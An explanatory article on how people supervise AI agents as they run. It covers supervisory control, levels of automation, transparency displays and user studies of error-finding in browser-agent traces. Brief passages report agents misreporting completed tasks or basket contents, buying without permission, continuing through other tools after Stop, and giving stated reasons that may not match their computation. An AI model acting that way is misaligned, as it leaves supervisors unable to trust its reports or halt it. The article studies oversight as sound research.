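# Watching, interrupting and taking over from AI systems as they run, and how much control this gives people

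## What a person needs in order to control an automated system

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system in which a person can approve, correct or stop the work while it runs. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driver-assistance systems and many of the AI products that browse the web or write software for their users. The person needs a way to change what the system does, and needs to know enough about the work to do so well. Observability is how well a person can tell from the display what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Much of the research on both needs comes from human factors, the field that studies how people interact with equipment, which began studying automation decades before today's AI systems existed.

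Suppose a user of Google's Chrome browser wants two museum tickets for Saturday afternoon and types the request into the side panel for Gemini, Google's AI model. A feature called auto browse does the work. It is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a browser or a command line. The user is its supervisor, the person who watches an automated system and may intervene. Plant operators and drivers of partly automated cars are supervisors too. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks a start button, and the agent then starts work. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the side panel lists each step as it happens and that the user can visit other sites in the meantime. The trace is the record of plan, actions and stated reasons that the supervisor sees.

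Now suppose the agent finds the right museum but clicks on Sunday instead of Saturday. The supervisor can press "Stop", which is an interrupt, a signal that makes a running system stop or change course. Or the supervisor can press "Take over task", choose Saturday by hand and give the task back. Switching from automatic to manual operation in this way is called a takeover. If the supervisor does neither, there may still be a chance to catch the mistake, because auto browse is meant to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form. A pause in which the system asks a person to allow or refuse its next action is called an approval prompt. Google also promised a pause before purchases in its launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, and 9to5Google reported that the user has to press the buy button personally. Other browser agents, including Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI,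 offer similar controls.

The agent may still get the tickets wrong. Google warns that it might put the wrong quantity in the basket, buy something without permission or report a task as finished when it is not. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Catching these mistakes therefore depends a good deal on the attention of someone who used the agent to avoid doing the task.

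### The supervisor's work

Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before there were browser agents. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes it as starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. The term is based on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager.

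The supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. For the ticket buyer, this means deciding on Saturday, typing the request, watching the trace, stopping the agent when it picks the wrong date, and specifying the date more precisely next time. The cycle contains smaller loops. The supervisor monitors and makes minor adjustments almost continuously, takes longer to go from intervening to giving new instructions, and applies the lessons to planning only after a long delay. Sheridan's *Automation* adds a diagnosis step between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor who sees that the agent has chosen Sunday still needs to find out whether it misread the request or found Saturday sold out, because the two require different responses.

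Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator can see the passenger directly and doesn't need to know what the machinery is doing. In a complex system, the supervisor sees and acts through the computer and cannot be aware of everything that happens in it. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a well-designed system would give its supervisor exactly the information that a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest possible actions or at least describe their likely results.

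They added that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A person who doubts a reliable system spends time checking its low-level functions, and at some point prefers to do the job by hand. The opposite mistake is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong.

How much the supervisor has to do depends heavily on whether the system waits for their command. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes between robotic weapons with a human in the loop, which select targets and use force only on a human command, and those with a human on the loop, which do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general, in which a person in the loop is an active part of the operating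 cycle and a person on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary. The ticket buyer is on the loop while the agent searches and in the loop at the checkout. If a supervisor stops paying attention, the work halts when they are in the loop but continues when they are on it. The broad term "human-in-the-loop system" covers both positions. Neither guarantees that the person's judgement has much influence. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for the standard of meaningful human control, under which a person's reasons really shape what the system does and someone can answer for the result.

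### Levels of automation and situation awareness

Engineers also use finer scales. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed it into a general guide for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting without regard to the person. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls roughly between level five, where the computer carries out its proposal only if the person approves, and level six, where it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the proposal within a limited time. The 2000 paper also separates four functions that can each have their own level: gathering information, analysing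 it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Auto browse, for example, does nearly all of the searching and comparing of tickets but leaves the final click of the purchase to the user.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take control at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback but may have no direct way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every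 action. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same five levels and pairs higher autonomy with stricter governance.

The ticket-buying agent does not fit neatly on one level. A user who can take over at any moment has the power of a collaborator, and Feng and colleagues place Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, at that level. But a user who only answers the prompts is in practice an approver. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* objects that scales of this kind assume the user loses some control with every gain in automation, when a good design may offer plenty of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, also agreed with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave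 in complex systems. The levels are most useful as a record of who may do what, which is separate from how well the person will do it.

Control depends partly on what the person understands at the time, which human factors researchers call situation awareness. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. The definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen next. The ticket buyer perceives that the agent has selected the 14th, comprehends that the 14th is a Sunday and the request was for Saturday, and projects that the next click will put the wrong tickets in the basket. Failure at any level leaves the supervisor unprepared. Observability is a property of the system and its display, so a person can have an excellent display and still lack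 situation awareness because they are reading another tab.

### The oversight loop

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the system and the person as parts of one process. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a supervisor present is not enough by itself.

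The process is a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, and intervenes or leaves things alone. The overseer then monitors the result of any intervention. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist uses an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. This case and the ticket buyer's belong to the real-time layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues also describe slower layers, in which developers look for gradual decline in a model's performance or compliance officers enforce legal duties.

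On this account, an overseer monitors a system by looking for cues and accumulating them until there is enough evidence to step in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If the trace shows only "date selected", the cue is missing. If it shows "Sunday 14" among forty other lines, the cue is available but easy to miss. An overseer who notices "Sunday" may still wrongly assume that Saturday was sold out.

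Intervention requires both oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability means that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation correctly, and coordinates with anyone who shares the job. Intervention feasibility means that an available action would deal with the risk at hand without taking too much time, effort or money. The ticket buyer seldom lacks capability, since the account and bank card are the buyer's own and choosing a date takes no special skill. But intervention can become infeasible within a second. Once the agent has paid for non-refundable tickets, the buyer can still stop it, but that won't undo the purchase.

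Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The researchers used the template to describe oversight and did not measure how many errors overseers catch.

### Four probabilities

The loop does make clear why such a figure could be low even where each part of the system looks respectable. Several things have to go right in succession, so their probabilities multiply. The formula below is an illustration with invented figures, and neither the formula nor the figures come from a published study. It gives the chance that a supervisor prevents the harm from a single error:

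P(harm prevented) = P(the display shows the error) × P(the supervisor recognises it, if shown) × P(the supervisor acts in time, if they recognise it) × P(the action works, if in time)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose the display shows 90 per cent of errors, the supervisor recognises half of those and acts in time on 80 per cent of the ones they recognise, and the action works 95 per cent of the time. The probability of preventing the harm from an error is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34. Out of 100 errors, 90 appear on the display, and the supervisor recognises 45, acts in time on 36 and prevents the harm from about 34.

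A perfect display raises the product only to 0.38, because the supervisor still fails to recognise half of what it shows. Improving recognition from 0.5 to 0.9 with the original display would raise the product to 0.62. An approval prompt mainly affects the third factor, because the system waits for an answer and the supervisor can hardly be too late. Setting that factor to 1 gives a product of 0.43. The prompt does not by itself help the supervisor recognise a problem, so they may still look at two Sunday tickets and click yes.

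The last factor can fall short even when a button works as designed. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use auto browse for tasks on the web. Pressing "Stop" in the Chrome side panel ends the browsing, but Google says Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, perhaps through a remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a separate "Stop" in Spark's text box.

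Improving one factor can worsen another. A display that shows everything may bury the error among harmless details. If completing the display lowers recognition from 0.5 to 0.4, the product falls to 0.30, which is lower than at the start. This is a good reason to take seriously Sheridan and Hennessy's advice to show no more than the decision requires. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A supervisor who interrupts sound work loses time and may introduce new errors, a risk that Gaube and colleagues count against oversight. The following sections examine the four factors, starting with displays and what people recognise in them, then approval, interruption and takeover.

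## Displays that show a machine's goals, reasons and forecasts

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many partnerships between people and automated systems work at all only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly. Investigators, by contrast, often blame human error when such a partnership does a job badly. Christoffersen and Woods asked designers to build in observability from the beginning, together with directability, which lets users redirect the automation smoothly when they see a need to intervene. A stop button makes a browser agent crudely directable, and a box where the user can type "Saturday instead" without restarting the task makes it more directable.

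*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, and treats predictability as one of three separate requirements. A robot's actions should be predictable enough for others to rely on them when planning their own. The paper illustrates the three requirements with an earlier field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. Some of the robot's decisions puzzled them, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

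The designer starts by breaking the job into subtasks, listing what each one requires, and judging how well the robot can do it alone and whether a person could help. For example, if a robot sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, a person could confirm the identification. The display then has to show the object and indicate that its identification is uncertain, and the person needs a way to answer. The display can leave out details of subtasks where a person cannot help. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for enough of the three properties to support the cooperation they intend, because too much information can also be a problem.

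### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a US Army Research Laboratory model of what the screen should show. It defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model divides this information into three levels, which correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasons and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes the agent projects, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

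In an invented case that uses display elements from their report, an operator wants thermal images of a damaged bridge and has two drones available. The planning software recommends Drone B, on a route that loops north.

At level 1, the operator sees a map with the bridge marked as the goal, each drone's position and fuel, and the proposed route as a dashed line. This is enough to check that the software has the right bridge. But Drone A is visibly closer to the bridge and the loop in the route looks wasteful, so a sensible operator might well override a sound plan.

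At level 2, Drone A's icon is faint because the drone has no thermal camera, and shading across the direct path marks a no-fly zone. A row of coloured blocks shows how much fuel the trip will use, with a red line at the point where the drone would have to refuel. The operator can now see the reasons for the recommendation and correct any that are wrong. For example, if the authorities lifted the no-fly zone an hour ago and the software has not received the update, the operator can see that the plan relies on an outdated constraint and ask for the direct route. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments with the model, describes how people who have intelligence reports that the agent lacks can similarly tell it to ignore a constraint that doesn't matter.

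At level 3, the display adds an expected arrival in 14 minutes, an 85 per cent chance of usable images, and a wide band around the route because the wind report is six hours old. An operator who has just heard about a strong headwind can tell that the arrival time and the fuel estimate are too optimistic.

Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels every time. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. In the bridge example, "Drone B, 14 minutes, 85 per cent" would take a second or two to read, but it would hide the mistake about the no-fly zone.

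Uncertainty is particularly hard to display well. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks much larger when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found that the literature does not clearly establish which format is best, but they recommend considering ranges and graphics in place of bare probabilities. They cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which a display that marked the uncertainty around aircraft speed and heading worked better than the system's probability estimate, even when the estimate came with an explanation of its logic. Adding projected flight paths to the display did not significantly improve accuracy.

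### Judging whether a display works

A good display should lead people to accept correct recommendations and refuse wrong ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish five possible results:

| Recommendation | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Correct | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses correctly | Proper disuse |
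| Wrong | Overrides it but chooses wrongly | Error |

Misuse in this sense means overreliance, which a single accuracy score can hide. Suppose a planner is right in 80 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts every plan makes 80 correct decisions and catches no errors. A second operator accepts 64 of the 80 sound plans and correctly replaces 16 of the 20 bad ones, which also makes 80 correct decisions. Only the second operator provides any oversight, but that operator also rejects 16 good plans. Experiments therefore need to report acceptances and refusals separately.

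Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who learns from a display that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Many of the experiments measure trust, but a rise in trust is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

### Experiments with robots and unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. College students acted as operators in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. A simulated agent suggested which vehicles to send and by which routes, and the student chose which plan to carry out. The researchers compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

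With the fullest display, students were best at following the agent's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload. Their trust in the agent's suggestions also rose, though only when the display included uncertainty, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Forecasts and uncertainty appeared together, so the experiment could not show which had helped.

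In a follow-up with a slightly different interface, Stowers and colleagues separated the effects of forecasts and uncertainty. They compared a display of plans and reasons with one that added forecasts and another that added forecasts and uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, performance was again best with the most information, and workload did not increase. This time people took significantly longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Bhaskara notes that they also rated the display less usable once it showed uncertainty. People may therefore not perform best with the display they prefer.

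Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants to keep track of a robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad while also watching a virtual environment for threats. This is closer to how someone might glance at an agent's progress while doing something else. Each participant used four displays, with increasing amounts of information. When the display showed forecasts as well as goals and reasons, people were better at predicting what the robot would do than when it showed goals and reasons alone. They also understood its reasoning better, which suggests that a forecast can help people make sense of a reason. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload did not differ between displays. The effects were moderate, with the choice of display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores and 10 per cent of the variation in trust.

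Wright and colleagues' experiments, also covered in the 2018 review, are the clearest warning about extra detail. Participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

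In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Giving a reason for RoboLeader's advice made them less complacent, meaning less likely to accept the advice uncritically, and improved their choice of route without adding to their workload. Adding the age of the information returned results to roughly where they had been with no reason. The age of a fog report is relevant, since fog can clear in an hour, but the researchers suspected that participants found it ambiguous. Participants also reported more trust in the two conditions in which they were more complacent and performed worse, which is good evidence against treating trust as a measure of success.

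The second experiment gave people information about both routes. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons, and the reasons seemed to harm them more than they helped anyone else. A reason can prompt someone to check a recommendation, but it can also persuade them to accept it without checking.

### Reviews and later experiments

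Bhaskara found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance in the early experiments, but further information sometimes made it worse. Response time and workload mostly stayed the same. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent. For example, Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only with information about uncertainty, but Selkowitz and colleagues found that it rose with information about reasons and not uncertainty. The evidence was also narrower than one would expect from the number of papers, since Chen was an author of most of them.

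Workload did increase in an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which the 2018 review also describes. Participants used an automated classifier to identify targets. When they could see how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the classification was, they identified more targets correctly, but they took longer and found the work more demanding. Displays like this require people to weigh the evidence themselves, which may be why the task took more time and effort.

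Later overviews disagree about how general the benefit is. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite narrative reviews and meta-analyses that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and find no increase in time or workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that transparency typically improves accuracy, but mentions studies with no benefit and one in which people became less accurate because they tended to agree with the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because ten studies with different displays, tasks and participants may be too few to give a precise average.

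More consistent results come from a series of experiments in which participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission, usually by accepting or rejecting automated advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports an effect size of 0.43 from its researchers' earlier comparisons of low- and high-transparency displays, in which each person used both. This means that accuracy was higher with the more transparent display by an average of a little under half a standard deviation. If the figure refers to differences within each person and those differences follow a normal distribution, about two people in three do better with the more transparent display. The researchers used the figure to plan a new experiment with 73 students and 150 missions, which examined whether people should be able to choose their own level of transparency.

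Other experiments with the task have examined what produces the benefit. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately. They expected extra information to matter most when people had no recommendation. Participants did seem to scrutinise the information more in that case, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Checking a proposed answer against the evidence may be easier than deriving one from it. People also decided faster and reported less workload with a high amount of additional information than with a medium amount.

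A display of the system's confidence was less useful. Tatasciore and colleagues found that people relied less on advice when the system showed low confidence. They rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. The display made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad, so it had no net benefit. Greater transparency did not change this.

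In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. This feedback did not improve their accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made after 12 seconds with decisions made after 25. People used the advice less accurately under the shorter limit. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not protect them from the effect of time pressure, presumably because they still had to read and understand the extra information. A supervisor with only a moment to stop an agent from paying for the wrong tickets may have the same problem.

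In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Finding no added workload in ship navigation too is useful because much of the other evidence comes from students assigning vehicles on a screen.

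### From planning software to neural networks

The experiments support showing people reasons and forecasts when they have to judge a recommendation. It is less clear how much such displays help someone supervise a browser agent. In the vehicle tasks, the participant is in the loop and knows when to judge because each trial requires a decision. The researchers also know the best answer in advance. A ticket buyer who is on the loop has to notice which steps need judging in a long series that is mostly correct, and there may be no single right answer. If the agent picks a morning slot because the afternoon is more expensive, only the buyer can decide whether that is a mistake.

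The tasks also provide little evidence about directability, since people mostly accept or reject what the system proposes. The 2018 review noted this gap and called for two-way communication, such as controls that let an operator change the priority of a constraint. In the bridge example, an operator who knows that the no-fly zone is gone could use such a control instead of rejecting the plan and working out a new one by hand.

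Another difficulty is ensuring that the displayed reasons are true. A conventional route planner compares quantities such as distance, fuel and sensor type, and its designers can display those same quantities. In experiments with a simulated agent, the researchers control both the recommendation and the explanation, so they can make the two match. A neural network, however, has no ready-made list of reasons to display. It calculates its answer using a very large number of internal values, and any explanation it gives in words is a further output that may not match that calculation.

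Of the three levels, reasons are much the hardest to check. Software can log the actions an agent takes, whatever led to them, and people can compare its forecasts with what later happens. But suppose a neural network had planned the drone's route and the display gave the no-fly zone as the reason for the northern loop. If the zone had played no part in the calculation, the operator could delete it from the map, ask for a new plan and get the same loop again.

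## Showing an agent's plans, actions and screen

A language model by itself only produces text. To click a button, it writes a request, and ordinary software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model. Every action passes through this software, so it can log them all. It is harder to turn the log into a trace that helps a supervisor notice mistakes.

### How a trace is made

The software adds a timestamped entry to the log whenever it calls the model or runs a tool. In the museum example, three consecutive entries might record the model's request to click on "Sunday 14", the click, and the page that loaded. The software groups these entries under a step of the plan, such as "Choose a date", and a language model summarises each group in a sentence or two. The software also attaches screenshots or a live view of the browser so the supervisor can compare the text with the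 page.

Some entries in a log of an agent's actions reveal much more than others. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mouse click means little on its own, even if it confirms something destructive. Higher-level commands are often easier to audit. A reader can see the date in "Book two tickets for Sunday 14" but not in "click at 412, 630". The information on the agent's screen may also be incomplete or out of date, in which case an accurate log of its actions can still omit something important.

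*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research system that displays most of this material. A lead agent called the Orchestrator directs others that browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. It first drafts a plan that gives each step a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. For example, if the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, one step is for the browsing agent to find the papers and another is for the coding agent to create the file. The user can edit the plan directly, ask for changes in writing or request a new plan, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan.

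Once work begins, the Orchestrator repeatedly fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and what it should do. If the plan needs to change, the user sees a new version to approve. Otherwise the chosen agent acts. If this is the browsing agent, it returns a list of its actions with a screenshot. When the Orchestrator marks a step as complete, a progress bar advances and the step's actions collapse under a heading that the user can reopen.

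Half of the display shows the text and the other half shows a live browser, where the user can see what the agent is about to click or take over. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. At the end, the user receives a final answer and any files, and can check the answer by reviewing the steps or asking questions.

Collapsing an agent's actions under the steps of its plan hides a lot. In tests on a set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, with events typically about five seconds apart, and the median plan had two steps. This suggests around twenty events under two headings. Unsuccessful runs took a median of 237 seconds, so a task that runs long is a hint that something may be wrong.

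The headings also depend on the model's judgement. A completed step called "Choose Saturday" means the model considered the step finished. A screenshot of the order page with Saturday's date on it is better evidence that Saturday was chosen.

### What commercial agents show

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. Another six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Five of the 30 offered a "watch mode" for real-time oversight of critical actions. The researchers relied on documentation and demonstrations and did not test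 the agents, so some products may have shown more than their developers described.

The display can differ even between products from one company. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, the AI Agent Index's profile of OpenAI's agent, users could switch between an activity view, which showed the agent's reasoning and actions, and a desktop view, which showed the windows it was using. The agent also required the user's oversight for sensitive tasks. For ordinary ChatGPT, the index lists a summarised version of the reasoning.

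### Finding errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using Magentic-UI's display or alternatives to it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could use the plan editor, the live browser and the other controls. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, find every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Among the attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task.

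The only failure in the pizza task came after a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had treated the family as living outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The counts of wrong results therefore include some errors that participants noticed but did not correct.

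Participants nevertheless found the system fairly easy to use. Mozannar and colleagues report a usability score of about 75 out of 100 from a 12-person study. They quote many of the same remarks, which suggests that both papers describe the same sessions. Some participants checked code and screenshots thoroughly, while others looked only at the final answer or investigated further only if it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

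For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary had citations linking its statements to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, a requirement might be to include both children, and an assumption might be that the family would bring no guests.

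Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task earlier and were returning to a finished answer. They had to decide whether it was correct, and could still consult the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

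The detection rates are 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. People also did a different set of tasks with each display, so some of the difference may be because some errors were easier to spot. The requirements list looks promising, but people spent over two minutes longer on each answer when they used it.

In the final study, the list was part of the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and one that closely resembled the original. With each interface, they judged four finished answers, two of which were wrong.

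With the original display, 35 of 48 judgements were correct (73 per cent), compared with 37 (77 per cent) with the new one. The published averages for the different groups of answers imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from their accepting two more correct answers.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in the correct answers they accepted averaged 5.05 with the original display and 4.71 with the new one, so with the new display confidence no longer helped to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A person who feels unsure may look again or ask someone else, and the new display seems to have weakened that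 safeguard.

These estimates are all imprecise. The standardised effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a large improvement. The interval for the time saved in catching errors also included the possibility of no change, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excluded it. The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, and a system that generated them automatically could make further mistakes.

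In the second and third studies, participants reviewed runs that had already finished, so they could not stop the agent partway. Participants in the final study also knew their job was to judge each answer, and half of all the answers they judged were wrong. People probably check less carefully in ordinary use, especially if the agent is usually right. Some participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday life.

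### Why people miss errors

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process looked reasonable, for example because the agent had visited a sensible website and taken logical steps. But a reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. An agent that opens the museum's official site, finds the calendar and goes to the checkout follows the same route whether it clicks on Saturday or Sunday. The flowchart mainly showed the route, which may be why it had the lowest detection rate.

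Hiding the process altogether would not solve the problem. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had children, as the task required. People also found it hard to interpret results without knowing how the agent had reached them. They went back to the original trace eight times with the requirements list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

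Showing too much detail causes other problems. Participants in the first study complained about wordy reasoning and repetitive screenshots, and some struggled to catch up after looking away. In the final study, people often checked what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. These easy checks could make them feel that they had checked enough.

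A summary saves reading but can leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake. "Found the ticket prices" would describe both an agent that read the youth price on the aquarium's website and one that guessed it. A summary based on the log can also repeat the log's mistakes. When Magentic-UI's trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers marked the requirement with a green tick, as an automatic summary might. These ticks may have made people more confident in wrong answers.

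Errors of omission are particularly hard to see because the log doesn't show a website that the agent never visited or a recipe that it never scrolled down to. Every participant in the final study felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. Participants in the second study wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and what alternatives it had not pursued.

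Listing assumptions exposes some of these gaps. In one task, the agent had to choose a breed of dog and picked the most common. A participant found it useful to see that choice stated instead of having to look for it in the trace. Other assumptions seem to come from a website's layout. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, where one page listed all the prices, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors lived in Washington. On the aquarium's website, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they did not.

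The right answer to some of the choices depends on what the user prefers, and the user may not have a preference until the trace shows that there is a choice. For example, the aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as an average, the highest price or weekend prices only.

### Letting people change the plan

An editable plan lets the supervisor settle such matters before the agent starts. In the Magentic-UI sessions, participants often edited plans to include their own preferences, and many found this easy. But checking a plan for mistakes is harder than adding a preference.

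*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent carried out six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Its initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

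The researchers counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50 per cent. Group scores ranged from 75 to 97 per cent on tasks that began with a correct plan, but from 3 to 27 per cent on tasks that began with a flawed one. Participants came close to trusting every initial plan, which would also have produced a score of 50 per cent. The flawed plans were well organised and covered most of what the task required, which probably made them convincing.

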